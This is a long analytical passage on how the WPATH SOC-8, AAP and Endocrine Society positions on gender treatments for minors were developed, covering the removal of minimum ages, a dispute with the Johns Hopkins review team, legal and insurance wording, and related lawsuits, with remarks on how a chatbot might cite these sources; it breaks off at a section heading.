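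Jon Arcelus, another co-chair, argued against giving in and deleting the ages. Arcelus predicted that without them, some clinicians would go back to SOC-7 and others would refer patients for genital surgery at 15 or 16. Arcelus also said that deleting ages the committee had approved would "make a joke of our methodology", and dismissed the AAP's own guidance as the work of a "few friends who think the same". Bouman thought the AAP's comments offered little evidence.

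Both men rejected raising the minimum ages to 18, which they considered unethical. Arcelus gave the example of a young trans man who starts testosterone at 15 and would then have to live with breasts for at least three more years.

On September 10 the chairs met the AAP, agreed to remove the ages and add a short sentence, and asked WPATH's board to approve the new text rather than holding another Delphi vote. In Exhibit 188 they mentioned no new study and gave this reason: "We are hoping that by doing this, the AAP will be more satisfied".

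The deletion went further than Szilagyi's letter, which objected to the minimum ages for surgery but did not mention the one for hormones. If the AAP thought WPATH had too little evidence for surgery at 15 or 17, removing the ages did little to solve that problem. The change probably appealed to both associations because it let the AAP avoid accepting surgery at 15 without requiring WPATH to set the minimum at 18.

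### The "correction"

When SOC-8 came out later that month, the *International Journal of Transgender Health*, which published it, issued a "correction" listing the deleted passages. These included the minimum ages and a statement that experts had set the ages for irreversible surgery after reviewing the literature. SOC-8 kept its advice against phalloplasty before 18. The journal later withdrew the correction, saying it referred to a version "published in error".

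The exhibits support the account that WPATH decided to remove the ages before SOC-8's release and that the journal first posted the wrong version. Cantor claims instead that WPATH removed them after publication.

Not all the authors knew why WPATH had removed the ages. Cantor quotes one who was getting questions from Dutch and international reporters and had to ask colleagues "what your arguments were to remove it". Another wrote that nobody had wanted the changes. That is hard to reconcile with a September 10 email in which a WPATH official told the AAP that the adolescent chapter's team had agreed to the new version, though the team may have accepted it without liking it.

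In public, WPATH's representatives gave two other reasons. One official told Reuters that the final version "puts the emphasis back on individualized patient care", because a minimum age could become a last hurdle that encourages superficial assessments. According to Cantor, Amy Tishelman, who co-wrote SOC-8, told WPATH's conference that removing the ages would protect clinicians from lawsuits if they treated someone younger than the minimum. In Cantor's account, neither explanation mentions Levine or the AAP.

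### Who caused the deletion?

Laidlaw concludes that WPATH first changed the ages because of Levine and then removed them because of the AAP, against its own experts' advice. The emails support most of this, because WPATH's leaders gave these reasons privately at the time, when they had little cause to invent them.

Levine's part in the final deletion is less certain. In their request to the board, the chairs named only the AAP. But according to a September 9 email quoted by Laidlaw, publication had been on hold since the September 3 call with Levine. Bouman's notes marking passages about the ages for deletion, in Exhibit 188, are time-stamped from about 4 a.m. US Eastern time on September 5, hours before WPATH emailed the draft to the AAP and three days before Szilagyi's letter. So Levine's call may well have prompted WPATH to reconsider, with the AAP's objection then settling the matter.

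No exhibit shows that Levine or the White House asked the AAP to intervene, so Bouman's suspicion of a setup is unconfirmed. The record gives Levine's reasons only secondhand, in emails by people at WPATH, so it can't show whether she had medical objections that they left out.

### Do fixed ages conflict with individual assessment?

Cantor calls the explanation given to Reuters "fabricated", which is too strong because the AAP had asked for individual decisions before WPATH deleted the minimum ages. The explanation left out the pressure on WPATH, but the argument for individual decisions should still be answered separately.

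Adolescents mature at different speeds, so a cautious doctor may judge one 15-year-old ready for hormones and a 17-year-old not ready. If the standards listed a minimum age, a less careful doctor might approve treatment just because a patient had reached it.

Still, the draft had already addressed most of this. It required a full assessment at every age and allowed exceptions below the minimum, which is why Arcelus thought the AAP's case-by-case approach and WPATH's were "the same thing". A minimum age is also most useful when the assessment is poor, and emails that Cantor quotes show WPATH members themselves discussing "sloppy" assessments of young people. WPATH kept the minimum age for phalloplasty because of its high complication rate, but keeping it still shows that WPATH did not think individual assessment rules out age limits in general.

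### What evidence had supported the ages?

Eli Coleman, SOC-8's lead author, wrote of the minimum ages in a July 2, 2022 email, "The only evidence we had for establishing this was expert opinion" (Exhibit 186). Arcelus thought this understated the support for the ages, which had "background evidence" even though no study had tested them directly.

For hormones, the draft text in Exhibit 188 cited the Endocrine Society's allowance for starting before 16 and repeated its warning that few studies cover treatment before 14. Its main medical argument for starting earlier was that a long wait on puberty blockers might weaken bones. It also said that going through puberty later than one's friends might be stressful, but acknowledged that nobody had studied this explicitly.

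For chest surgery, the 2022 standards cited studies in which young patients were satisfied and few regretted the operation during follow-up. For vaginoplasty (the construction of a vagina), they cited a few small studies reporting better psychological functioning. They also gave practical reasons, such as that recovery may be easier while a patient still lives with family. A survey of 20 surgeons affiliated with WPATH had found that slightly more than half had performed vaginoplasty on minors, though this doesn't show that the practice was wise.

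None of this is a reason to choose 14 over 15 for hormones, or 17 over 18 for genital surgery. The only studies that had followed patients into adulthood came from the Netherlands, where doctors considered blockers at 12, hormones at 16 and surgery after 18, with some exceptions. WPATH's best evidence therefore came from patients treated at higher ages than it proposed, and WPATH wrote that it was "not clear" whether departing from the Dutch approach would produce the same results.

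The minimum ages were a judgment that WPATH's committee had approved by vote, not a finding. WPATH deleted them without replacing them with a better judgment. A chatbot can accurately tell the parent that WPATH sets no minimum age for hormones, but it would be wrong to imply that WPATH studied the question and found that age doesn't matter.

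## How were evidence and legal strategy handled in writing those standards?

WPATH planned SOC-8 as an evidence-based guideline and paid an independent team at Johns Hopkins University to review the research. WPATH then claimed a right to approve what the team published, although the contract gave it no such right. Some SOC-8 authors judged wording by how courts and insurers would respond to it.

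The evidence varies in quality, and most of it comes from *Boe v. Marshall*, the lawsuit that also produced the emails about the minimum ages. Letters and contracts document the dispute with Johns Hopkins, but much of the evidence about lawyers consists of short passages that Alabama's expert witnesses picked from roughly 100,000 pages.

### The planned method

Science-Based Medicine, a website that has defended SOC-8, reported that WPATH's September 2022 press release described a rigorous five-year effort by more than 120 professionals, based partly on extensive literature reviews.

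The planning documents in the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Exhibit 168* (2024) describe the intended process for writing SOC-8. Each chapter's team would list the decisions it wanted to give advice on, then draft two types of statement: "evidence-based" statements, which would rest on a systematic review and carry a grade, and "good practice" statements, which would cover common sense and need no review. A steering committee would then revise the drafts, and SOC-8's members would vote on them online in up to three rounds. The 2018 plan required 80% approval, but WPATH later lowered the threshold to 75%.

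Sorting the recommendations probably mattered more than voting on them, because a chapter could avoid a review by classing its advice as good practice. The vote couldn't correct for this because it measured only agreement among the voters. Kaliebe (2024) wrote in *Supplemental Expert Report of Kristopher Kaliebe, M.D*, prepared for Alabama, that all of SOC-8's contributors had to be WPATH members.

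In July 2018 the Hopkins team expected systematic reviews in eight of the 19 planned chapters, including the one on children and, less certainly, the one on adolescents. By June 2020 WPATH listed six chapters with systematic reviews: assessment, primary care, hormones, surgery, reproductive medicine and voice therapy. The list did not include the chapters on children, adolescents or mental health. However, the hormone and surgery chapters cover adolescents as well as adults, so their reviews may have included some evidence on younger patients.

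WPATH also fell short on grading the evidence. The chapter template called for each evidence-based recommendation to list the certainty of its evidence. But in a strategic plan written after publication, which Cantor attributes to SOC-8's lead author, Eli Coleman, the writer acknowledged that "we did not use GRADE explicitly". Without those grades, a chatbot can accurately report that WPATH recommends a treatment but has no rating to show how good WPATH thought the evidence was.

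Besides the statements on ages, the authors reopened at least one other statement that had passed the vote. The adult assessment chapter had advised clinicians to recommend treatment only when a patient had "well-documented" and persistent gender incongruence (a mismatch between sex and gender identity). Critics objected that this made clinicians judge whether someone was really transgender. The authors proposed new wording that focused on whether the incongruence was marked and persistent, which they said matched the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual. Kaliebe infers that clinicians no longer have to establish that the incongruence exists. That seems too strong, since it is hard to judge whether incongruence has persisted without first establishing that it exists. Kaliebe doesn't report whether the committee voted again.

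### The contract with Johns Hopkins

Karen Robinson, who directed Johns Hopkins' Evidence-based Practice Center, first sent WPATH a proposal in April 2017. *Exhibit 167* (2024), from the Alabama Attorney General's Office, documents the negotiations and much of what followed. The final contract, for $196,307, began in April 2018. Robinson's team would help design the process, conduct systematic reviews, grade the evidence, and advise the chapter writers on turning it into recommendations.

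WPATH and Robinson disagreed about publication before the work had started. In December 2017 WPATH's staff told Robinson that its board wanted to approve every use of the data, to have "some control over the context". Robinson refused. In March 2018 she wrote that "a sponsor cannot change or suppress publication of research", and that current standards for guidelines require an independent review team.

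Robinson got most of what she wanted. Under the contract, WPATH had 30 days to comment on a manuscript, and the team had to give those comments "due regard". WPATH could also ask the team to delete confidential information, but it had no veto.

In January 2019 Robinson reported that the team was working on reviews to answer 34 questions and 23 subquestions. It is unclear how many reviews it delivered. A single review can answer several questions, so critics shouldn't treat these figures as a count of finished reviews that WPATH suppressed.

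### WPATH's approval policy

On June 11, 2020, WPATH adopted a policy that gave it the veto Robinson had refused. Anyone who wanted to publish from the reviews had to intend to use the data "for the benefit of advancing transgender health in a positive manner". They also had to involve at least one transgender person in designing, drafting and approving the article, along with either a leader or representative of the relevant SOC-8 chapter or one of SOC-8's chairs. SOC-8's chairs and WPATH's board would then vote on whether to allow publication.

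The policy also required authors to state that they alone were responsible for the content, so readers would have had little reason to suspect that the sponsor had voted on the article.

The Hopkins team submitted two manuscripts to WPATH on July 27. On August 26 WPATH's executive committee asked Robinson to put both "on hold" because no chapter representative had helped to design, draft and approve them. The committee said WPATH's board and SOC-8's chairs had "many concerns" about the papers, but didn't explain them in the letter. WPATH also revised the policy to require approval of a proposal before anyone wrote the article, and said it might hold some articles until it had published SOC-8.

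In October WPATH sent SOC-8's authors another message about the policy. Robinson replied that WPATH had misread the contract, that its policy did not bind Johns Hopkins, and that the university's rules on academic freedom prohibited such restrictions. She wrote that she had made these points "several times", and she copied in the university's lawyers. The next day she told her team to keep submitting manuscripts and to tell her if anyone from WPATH or a journal's editorial board contacted them.

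The team published at least one review despite the dispute. A journal received its article on hormones and mental health on October 5, 2020, and published it in February 2021. All six authors were at Johns Hopkins. They wrote that WPATH had supplied the research question and reviewed the protocol, evidence tables and report, but had no role in the analysis or drafting.

### Why did WPATH want approval?

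WPATH's stated reason, given in its August letter, was that involving chapter members would ensure "adequate standards of form and content in trans health care", and it offered to help the team find someone. This is a reasonable argument for asking specialists to comment, because reviewers who know statistics well can still misunderstand a treatment. But the contract already let WPATH comment, so the argument doesn't explain why it also needed a veto.

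The Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine (SEGM), a group critical of WPATH's approach, gives a harsher explanation in *WPATH Influence Undermines WHO’s Transgender Guidelines*. SEGM says WPATH acted because two reviews of hormone treatments gave WPATH less support than it had hoped for.

The timing doesn't fit this very well. WPATH's board had asked for control in 2017, before the team had any results, and it adopted the policy six weeks before the team submitted the two manuscripts, though WPATH might have seen earlier drafts. The published review was also mildly favorable to hormones, so WPATH had no obvious reason to suppress it.

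But a veto agreed in advance is a problem even if WPATH never used it to suppress an unfavorable result. If a sponsor can block unwelcome reviews, the published ones will look more favorable than the full set. An AI that searches the literature can't easily correct for this, because it finds only the reviews that were published.

### What did the reviewers find about adolescents?

Only three of the 20 studies in the hormone review were about adolescents, and those three had about 140 participants in total. The team concluded that hormones may improve quality of life and reduce depression and anxiety, and it drew the same conclusion for adolescents as for adults. It rated the strength of evidence for each of these outcomes as low, and found too little evidence to conclude anything about deaths by suicide.

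The Hopkins team is also often quoted as having found "little to no evidence" about children and adolescents. That evidence consisted of three small studies. The remark is about the amount of research, so it doesn't show that the treatments fail.

SOC-8's adolescent chapter states that there were too few studies for a systematic review of treatment outcomes, so the authors wrote a short narrative review instead. In a narrative review, authors choose which studies to discuss without a method fixed in advance.

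This reason is weak, because the Institute of Medicine requires a systematic review even where research is scarce. The Hopkins team had finished a protocol for the adolescent chapter by January 2019, and the group writing the hormone chapter had asked for reviews of puberty blockers' psychological and long-term effects. So a systematic review was possible, and it would probably have shown that the evidence was thin. The narrative review does acknowledge that there were few studies, but readers can't tell whether the studies it includes were chosen fairly.

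### Writing with lawsuits in mind

In the most damaging statement about lawyers, quoted by Kaliebe, an unnamed SOC-8 contributor worried that an evidence-based review "reveals little or no evidence" and leaves the authors in an "untenable position" for "affecting policy or winning lawsuits". The contributor added that "social justice lawyers" shared this concern.

The sentence records a worry that lawyers also raised. It doesn't show that they advised anyone to skip a review, or that anyone working on the chapter skipped one for this reason, which would have broken the most basic rule of guideline writing. The excerpt also doesn't identify the chapter, so it isn't clear that the writer had treatments for minors in mind.

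Other authors discussed particular words. One, an expert witness in two federal cases, objected to phrases such as "insufficient evidence" and "limited data" because opponents would use them to argue that the treatments were experimental. This author considered that argument "erroneous", so probably saw the change as preventing a misunderstanding. But a guideline has to tell doctors when data are limited, even if that helps the other side in court. A model trained on the edited text would also learn to overstate the evidence.

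Cantor alleges that some authors put legal impact ahead of scientific accuracy. He cites an email whose writer hoped SOC-8 would affect law and policy "even if the wording isn't quite correct" for people with the writer's background. Cantor gives the same document number for a comment about epidemiology, in which the writer feared that courts would dismiss "estimates" as unreliable guesses. So the email was probably about what to call population figures, and it is misleading for Cantor to present it as a general admission.

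WPATH also considered asking lawyers to review the draft. Its executive committee's agenda for September 1, 2021, listed three possible reviewers, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Lambda Legal, which both cite WPATH's standards in lawsuits. One author objected, saying they didn't recall the Endocrine Society's guidelines going through legal review. Another replied that they had agreed to the WPATH review "long ago". Kaliebe's excerpts don't show whether it took place. Lawyers can usefully check a guideline for ambiguity, but these two groups also had an interest in winning their lawsuits.

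Litigation also affected what WPATH's members could say in public. In October 2021 the psychologist Erica Anderson, then the outgoing president of WPATH's US branch, told a journalist that some clinicians were rushing young people into treatment. The branch's board reprimanded her in a letter for giving the interview to an author with "known biases" while "litigation is in progress". Several board members privately shared her worry, and one wrote, "Everyone, we have a problem." WPATH's public statements therefore made the consensus look stronger than it was.

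### "Medical necessity"

SOC-8 describes many treatments as medically necessary, including puberty blockers, hormones, genital surgery, facial surgery, hair removal and voice therapy. Who pays for treatment in the United States often depends on this phrase. One author called it "at the center of all reimbursement for trans care in the US", and another pointed out that prisons must provide medically necessary care. The US health department's review of treatments for minors, HHS (2025), also describes insurance as one of the main ways WPATH influences American medicine.

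Authors chose the wording with insurance coverage in mind. According to Kaliebe, one said that the definition of medical necessity came from the American Medical Association and would help patients appeal when insurers refused to pay. The same author disliked its description of treatment as a response to illness but still thought it important. Another suggested adding a statement on medical necessity to the adolescent chapter, because insurers often challenged puberty blockers and chest surgery for minors. A third was pleased that the category was "very very broad" and that any "goodwilling" clinician could use it.

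Kaliebe concludes that the phrase was mainly a device for getting insurers to pay. That conclusion has a good deal of support, but writing a guideline in terms that insurers recognize isn't sinister. Patients can't benefit from recommended treatments they can't afford, and authors who sincerely believed the treatments were necessary had good reason to say so clearly.

The phrase "medically necessary" can be mistaken for a finding about evidence. Kaliebe objects that SOC-8 never sets out a systematic way of deciding which treatments are necessary, or compares their costs with their benefits. A chatbot that tells the parent of the 14-year-old that hormones are "medically necessary" would be repeating a judgment about coverage as though it were a rating of the evidence. It could instead attribute the phrase to WPATH and give the certainty of the evidence separately.

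### Conflicts of interest

WPATH chose its authors before collecting their conflict-of-interest forms. In July 2018, after WPATH had made its choices, Robinson advised that members should normally disclose their interests when they are nominated, since a conflict might be a reason not to choose someone. That December, she wrote in an email included in the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Exhibit 166* (2024) that "unfortunately, this was not done here" and that she expected "many, if not most" members to have competing interests.

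Some authors disliked the new form, which Robinson had drafted. Jamie Feldman, a doctor, said that the questions about non-financial interests would require her to describe her entire career. She also couldn't promise that she had no conflict with recommendations nobody had written yet. Gail Knudson, a past president of WPATH, replied that the aim was transparency, not disqualification.

Cantor claims that the form had no question about direct financial conflicts. It had no specific question about income from providing the treatments, which is a serious gap because the Institute of Medicine counts such income as a conflict. But the wording Cantor quotes covered fees and salaries from organizations with related interests, with expert testimony as an example, and "any other financial interests", so an author who earned money as an expert witness had a clear place to disclose it.

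WPATH's best defense is that guideline authors usually practice in their field. One member wrote on the form that "everyone involved in SOC process has a non-financial interest", which would be true of most panels of specialists. Robinson sent WPATH, as an example, a federal policy on evidence reviews that noted a continuing debate about whether expertise can outweigh the bias from professional interests.

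This defense justifies having such people on the panel, but under the Institute of Medicine's rules they should be a minority. WPATH could have recruited more methodologists, or pediatricians and psychiatrists who didn't provide the treatments. Its rule that contributors must be WPATH members made that harder.

### The allegations by chapter

Most of SOC-8 concerns adults. Of the 19 chapters planned in 2018, only two were solely about children or adolescents, though several others covered both adolescents and adults. Some of the faults below affect the whole document, and others matter mainly for one age group.

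| Alleged fault | Document | Reply | Chapters affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WPATH claimed a veto over the Hopkins team's articles | WPATH's 2020 policies and letter, in *Exhibit 167* | WPATH wanted its specialists to check quality, and the hormone review came out anyway | Those with commissioned reviews, which mostly concern adults |
| The authors wrote a narrative review of outcomes for adolescents instead of a systematic one | SOC-8's adolescent chapter | Too few studies existed | Adolescents |
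| WPATH did not use GRADE explicitly | Strategic plan quoted by Cantor | SOC-8 still drew on literature reviews and expert votes | All |
| Authors reopened a statement after the vote | Emails quoted by Kaliebe | The new wording matched an international diagnosis | Adult assessment |
| Authors feared that a review or frank wording would lose lawsuits | Emails quoted by Kaliebe | The excerpts show worries, and don't show lawyers ordering changes | Not identified |
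| WPATH planned a legal review by advocacy groups | Agenda quoted by Kaliebe | The excerpts don't establish that it happened | All |
| Authors used "medical necessity" to secure insurance payments | Emails quoted by Kaliebe | Insurers require the term, and the authors believed it applied | All that recommend treatments, including blockers for minors |
| WPATH chose authors before collecting full disclosures | Robinson's emails, in *Exhibit 166* | Specialists usually have such interests, and WPATH did ask for disclosure later | All |

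## How were the AAP and Endocrine Society positions made?

The AAP, the Endocrine Society and WPATH developed their positions differently, though people often cite them as if they had all done the same work. The AAP published a policy statement in 2018 without a systematic review, and ordered one in 2023. The Endocrine Society published a graded guideline in 2017, but the systematic reviews it commissioned covered heart risk and bones, not mental health.

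### What the AAP recommended in 2018

The AAP's statement, *Ensuring Comprehensive Care and Support for Transgender and Gender-Diverse Children and Adolescents*, names one individual author, Jason Rafferty, a pediatrician and child psychiatrist. Two AAP committees and its section on LGBT health share the byline.

Most of the recommendations concern access and support. The AAP wanted clinics to be welcoming, families to have access to therapy, insurers to cover medical and (where indicated) surgical treatment, and pediatricians to lobby for protective laws. It listed hormones as an option from early adolescence onward, and surgery as mainly for adults, with case-by-case exceptions. A chatbot relying on the statement could tell the parent of the 14-year-old that the AAP supports access to hormones, but the statement doesn't grade its recommendations or the evidence for them, and it doesn't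 advise on whether 14 is too young.

The AAP wrote more firmly about children's identities. Block (2023), in *US paediatric leaders back gender affirming approach while also ordering evidence review*, quotes its claim that transgender children, even before puberty, "know their gender as clearly and as consistently" as other children at the same stage of development. The AAP also rejected "watchful waiting", in which clinicians wait to see how a child's identity develops, calling it "outdated" and writing that it withholds critical support.

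Calling the older approach "outdated" implies that better evidence supports a newer one. To show that, the AAP needed to compare the two approaches using all the relevant studies, but it had not commissioned a review that did so. In 2022 it nevertheless told the BMJ that the statement rested on a "rigorous evidence review".

### The dispute over its citations

The sex researcher James Cantor checked the AAP's references and argued, in a paper published online in 2019 by the *Journal of Sex & Marital Therapy*, that several did not support the claims they were cited for. Cantor later wrote one of Alabama's expert reports on WPATH.

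The clearest example is conversion therapy. The AAP wrote that attempts to stop young people from identifying as transgender had proved both ineffective and harmful. According to Cantor, the research it cited was about attempts to change sexual orientation, mostly in adults. Attempts to change a young person's gender identity may well be harmful too, but that would be an inference from a different group of patients, and the AAP presented it as an established finding.

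Cantor also objected that the AAP left out follow-up studies of children referred to gender clinics. In the 11 studies he counted, most of the children no longer wanted to transition by adolescence or adulthood. If that is right, waiting looks far more reasonable than the AAP suggested.

Defenders of the AAP's approach reply that the older studies used looser diagnoses. A boy could be diagnosed for preferring dolls and dresses without ever saying he was a girl, so some of the children who "stopped" being transgender may never have been transgender. This flaw is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages but not to omit the studies, because a systematic review would have included them and rated them lower for it.

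Both sides argue mainly about children who have not reached puberty. The follow-up studies therefore provide little evidence about a 14-year-old whose dysphoria has lasted into adolescence, and a chatbot shouldn't use them to predict that this patient will grow out of it.

### Reaffirming first, reviewing later

According to Block, some AAP members submitted resolutions two years in a row asking the academy to stop basing recommendations on narrative reviews and either use existing systematic reviews or commission its own. The April 2023 resolution had two dozen signatories and also asked the AAP to urge "extreme caution" over hormones and surgery for minors until the systematic review results were available.

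Two dozen people are a tiny fraction of the AAP's 67,000 members, and the resolutions' lead author, the pediatrician Julia Mason, helped found SEGM, the group critical of WPATH's approach. So the resolutions don't show that pediatricians in general had turned against the statement. But their main request was only that the AAP do what the Institute of Medicine had asked of guideline makers in 2011.

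In August 2023 the AAP's board voted to reaffirm the 2018 statement and authorized a systematic review, according to the academy's news service (Wyckoff, 2023, *AAP reaffirms gender-affirming care policy, authorizes systematic review of evidence*). The AAP promised an updated policy statement along with clinical and technical reports, and said it would invite comments from members and others. It did not issue the requested warning about caution. Mason told the BMJ she was "gratified" by the review but disappointed by the lack of precaution.

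The board's timing is easy to criticize. Gordon Guyatt, one of the developers of GRADE, told the BMJ that trustworthy guidelines come after systematic reviews. The AAP's chief executive, Mark Del Monte, said before the review meant to test the statement's principles that AAP leaders and the statement's authors were confident those principles remained in children's best interest.

The AAP did have a practical reason to act, because its policies come up for renewal on a regular schedule and letting this one lapse would have left pediatricians without guidance from the academy during the review. But it could have avoided that gap by extending the statement and telling readers plainly that the evidence was under review and might change the advice.

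The board's motive for ordering the review is also a little odd. According to Wyckoff, the board acted out of concern about access to care, after more than 20 states had passed bans. A political motive doesn't have to bias a review if the researchers are independent and free to publish. Johns Hopkins' dispute with WPATH shows why the contract terms matter, but the AAP's announcement did not describe them.

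More than three years later, neither the review nor the new guidance appears to have come out. In February 2026 the AAP was still citing the 2018 statement and the reaffirmation as its guidance. In October the US health department wrote to the AAP, the Endocrine Society and several others, asking for their current positions and evidence and a timeline for any planned revisions, according to Truthout's *HHS Demands Answers From Medical Orgs Over Support for Youth Gender-Affirming Care* (2026). The department gave them ten business days to reply.

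No one can tell from the delay what the review will find, because systematic reviews often run late and the AAP has been fighting lawsuits and investigations over this statement. But a chatbot that quotes the AAP's position can add that the academy itself ordered a review of the evidence in 2023 and does not seem to have published it.

### The AAP's defense

The AAP has defended the statement as medicine and as speech. Its fullest recent account is its *Petition to Quash or Limit Civil Investigative Demand* (2026), which its lawyers filed in February to resist a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demand for documents. In it, the AAP calls the statement "clinical guidance reflecting scientific research and evidence-based strategies". It also says that doctors should decide on treatment case by case with the family, and that "the medical community recognizes" gender-affirming care as the appropriate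 treatment for young people with gender dysphoria.

The emphasis on individual decisions fairly describes how the AAP approached surgery, and it matches the letter the AAP sent WPATH in 2022. It describes the passage on watchful waiting less well, because there the AAP dismissed the entire approach rather than leaving the choice to the doctor and family.

In most of the rest of the petition, the AAP argues that its statement isn't commercial speech and so falls outside the FTC's authority. It points out that it is a nonprofit, gives its guidance away, doesn't advertise it, and neither sells nor prices the treatments. It compares its guidance to a book on diabetes in an earlier case, where a court held that the agency's job was to stop misleading advertising, not to shield people from "novel or unproven medical ideas".

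This may be a strong legal argument, but it would protect a mistaken guideline as well as a correct one, so an AI can't treat its success as evidence about hormones. The AAP is arguing only that a consumer-protection agency shouldn't judge its ideas, not conceding that they are unproven.

After the health department published its review of treatments for minors in 2025, the AAP's president, Susan Kressly, said that the report "prioritizes opinions over dispassionate reviews of evidence" and misrepresented the medical consensus, according to Kiowa County Press' *HHS presses health care providers, hospitals to curb gender-affirming treatments for kids*. She also complained that the department had not consulted the AAP. Kressly is right to ask for dispassionate reviews of evidence, but the AAP's own statement doesn't meet that standard yet, and the academy would be in a better position to apply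 it to others if it had finished its own review.

### Florida's lawsuit

In December 2025 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued the AAP, WPATH and the Endocrine Society in a Florida court. He alleges that they broke the state's consumer-protection and racketeering laws by knowingly misleading the public about the evidence for treating minors. Legal Newsline's *Chicago judge* reports that the complaint traces the alleged scheme to standards WPATH published in 1998. Uthmeier says these standards had "no credible evidence" behind them, and that the Endocrine Society built on them in 2009 and the AAP did so in 2018.

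Florida's complaint sought $1 million from each association, another $10,000 for every false statement, and the forfeiture of the AAP's corporate charter, according to *The Seventh Circuit Takes the Rare Step of Overriding Its Own Panel* by the LGB Courage Coalition, a group critical of the AAP. Uthmeier later added an antitrust claim.

The AAP responded in March 2026 by suing Uthmeier in federal court in Chicago, arguing that the Florida case was retaliation for protected speech. Under *Younger v. Harris*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision, federal courts normally stay out of pending state cases, but they can step in when a state brings a case in bad faith.

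Judge Matthew Kennelly decided in June that this exception applied, and blocked Uthmeier from pursuing the AAP in Florida. All of Florida's claims required commercial activity, but the judge thought the statement looked like "scientific and medical advocacy, not a money-making scheme". Kennelly saw signs of bad faith in allegations he considered misleading, Uthmeier's public comments, and a three-month delay in serving the AAP with the lawsuit.

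Calling the statement "advocacy" helps the AAP in court, because the First Amendment strongly protects advocacy. But it also gives readers less reason to defer to the statement, since people expect a guideline panel to weigh the evidence on both sides and an advocate to argue for one.

On June 22 a panel of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, voted 2–1 to keep the injunction in place for the time being. Legal Newsline's *Chicago court keeps block on Fla. AG suit over kids transgender medicine* reports that the dissenting judge, Michael Scudder, called that "a grievous blow to federalism". But on July 8 the full court threw out the panel's opinion and suspended the injunction, which left Florida free to proceed. Five judges dissented from the suspension. The order appears in FindLaw's *American Academy of Pediatrics v. James Uthmeier*.

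In September the full court disposed of the appeal by deeming the case moot, according to Bott (2026) in *7th Circ. Debates Federalism, Bad-Faith Prosecution Limits*. Four judges still repeated the complaint about federalism, while others defended federal intervention as a "constitutional safety valve" against bad-faith prosecutions. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that opposes medical transition for minors, welcomed the removal of the injunction but noted that the court had not ruled on the merits.

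No judge in the Chicago litigation decided whether the AAP misled families about the evidence. That question is before the Florida court, which the AAP had asked to dismiss the case. The AAP was still waiting for a decision in July. A chatbot would be wrong to say that the June injunction vindicated the AAP's medical claims, or that the September ruling found that the AAP had deceived anyone.

### What the Endocrine Society recommends for adolescents

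The Endocrine Society's 2017 guideline is more useful to a doctor, because it advises on particular decisions and shows how firmly the panel held each recommendation. The Society appointed nine experts and a methodologist, and paid for the work from its general funds. The table covers the graded recommendations that matter most for minors.

| Recommendation | Strength | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|
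| Don't give blockers or hormones before puberty | Strong | Low |
| Discuss ways to preserve fertility before starting blockers or hormones | Strong | Moderate |
| For adolescents who meet the criteria and ask for treatment, start with puberty blockers | Weak | Low |
| Begin blockers once the first physical changes of puberty appear | Weak | Low |
| Where blocking puberty is indicated, use GnRH analogues (the standard type of blocker) | Strong | Low |
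| Start hormones at gradually increasing doses, after a team has confirmed lasting dysphoria and the capacity to consent, which most have by 16 | Strong | Low |
| If there are compelling reasons to start hormones before 16, have an expert team manage the treatment | Strong | Very low |
| During hormone treatment, check physical development every 3–6 months and lab results every 6–12 months | Weak | Low |
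| Delay genital surgery that removes the ovaries, testes or uterus until 18 or the legal age of majority | Weak | Low |
| Decide the timing of chest surgery for transgender males by their physical and mental health, with no set age | Weak | Very low |

The panel labelled some advice "good practice" and did not grade it. One example was that only mental health professionals with suitable training should diagnose gender dysphoria in children and adolescents.

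Only the advice on fertility is based on evidence rated above "low". The panel disclosed the low ratings and only suggested puberty blockers, so the rest of its advice isn't careless. Its strong recommendation on GnRH analogues covers which drug to use once the doctor and patient have decided to block puberty.

The larger weakness is that the panel didn't commission a systematic review of whether treatment relieves dysphoria, depression or suicidal thoughts, which is what families mostly want to know. It relied on individual studies and work by others for those outcomes, although the Institute of Medicine's standard would have required a systematic review. The two systematic reviews it did commission covered how hormones affect cholesterol and heart disease, and how they affect bones. These are proper questions for endocrinologists, who have to manage both risks.

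### Can the strong recommendations be justified?

Critics object to the Endocrine Society's strong recommendations because GRADE discourages making them on weak evidence, as Guyatt repeated to the BMJ in 2023. Strong recommendations can lead doctors to treat an open question as settled, as happened with hormone therapy after menopause.

Several of the Society's strong recommendations are justified despite this objection because they restrict treatment or make it safer. A child loses little by waiting until puberty starts to take blockers, because there is no puberty to suppress before then. An expert team takes time and money, but few patients would regret having one.

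The recommendation on starting hormones is the difficult one, because it can be read in two ways. It may mean that if a patient is going to take hormones, the doctor should wait for the team's assessment and raise the dose slowly. That is a precaution, so the low certainty of the evidence hardly matters. Or it may mean that doctors should start hormones once the team has agreed. In that case, the panel strongly recommended a partly irreversible treatment, with possible effects on fertility, on evidence it had rated as low certainty. Under GRADE, that would need a special justification, such as good reason to think that patients' lives are in danger without the drugs.

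The panel's wording fits the first reading somewhat better, since the recommendation covers adolescents who "request" hormones and details how to give them. But a hurried clinician or a language model could easily take it the second way. A chatbot can avoid the ambiguity by saying that the Society strongly advises conditions for starting hormones and rated the evidence as low.

The Society's case for treating adolescents at all rests on values as well as evidence. In its remarks on puberty blockers, the panel said it placed a high value on psychological well-being and on avoiding an unsatisfactory physical outcome once bodily features become irreversible, and a lower value on avoiding possible harm from early treatment. The underlying argument is that waiting also has permanent effects. A transgender girl who goes through male puberty will have a deeper voice and a larger frame that hormones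 begun at 18 won't reverse.

This is the best argument for acting on weak evidence, and GRADE permits panels to weigh values this way. But it applies only to patients who will still want to transition as adults. For someone who would have changed their mind, the harm comes from the permanent changes hormones cause, not from ordinary puberty. So the argument depends on how well clinicians can tell these patients apart, which is also a question about evidence. It can support a weak recommendation much more easily than a strong one.

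The Society has sometimes sounded more certain in public than its panel did. In a July 2023 letter to the *Wall Street Journal*, its then president, Stephen Hammes, wrote that more than 2,000 studies clearly showed that treatment improves well-being and reduces suicide risk. Twenty-one clinicians and researchers from nine countries disputed this in a reply. Even a large number of studies can provide only low-certainty evidence if most are small or lack a comparison group, and the Society's guideline panel had rated much of the evidence on adolescents as low certainty. When an association's letters and guideline differ, an AI should follow the guideline because it grades the evidence.

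The Endocrine Society had begun updating its guideline by 2024, but the 2017 edition still appears to be current. It is now nine years old, a year older than the previous edition was when it was replaced. Until the new edition is published, a chatbot should give the year when it cites the guideline, because the guideline's grades can't reflect anything published after 2017.

### How the two compare with SOC-8

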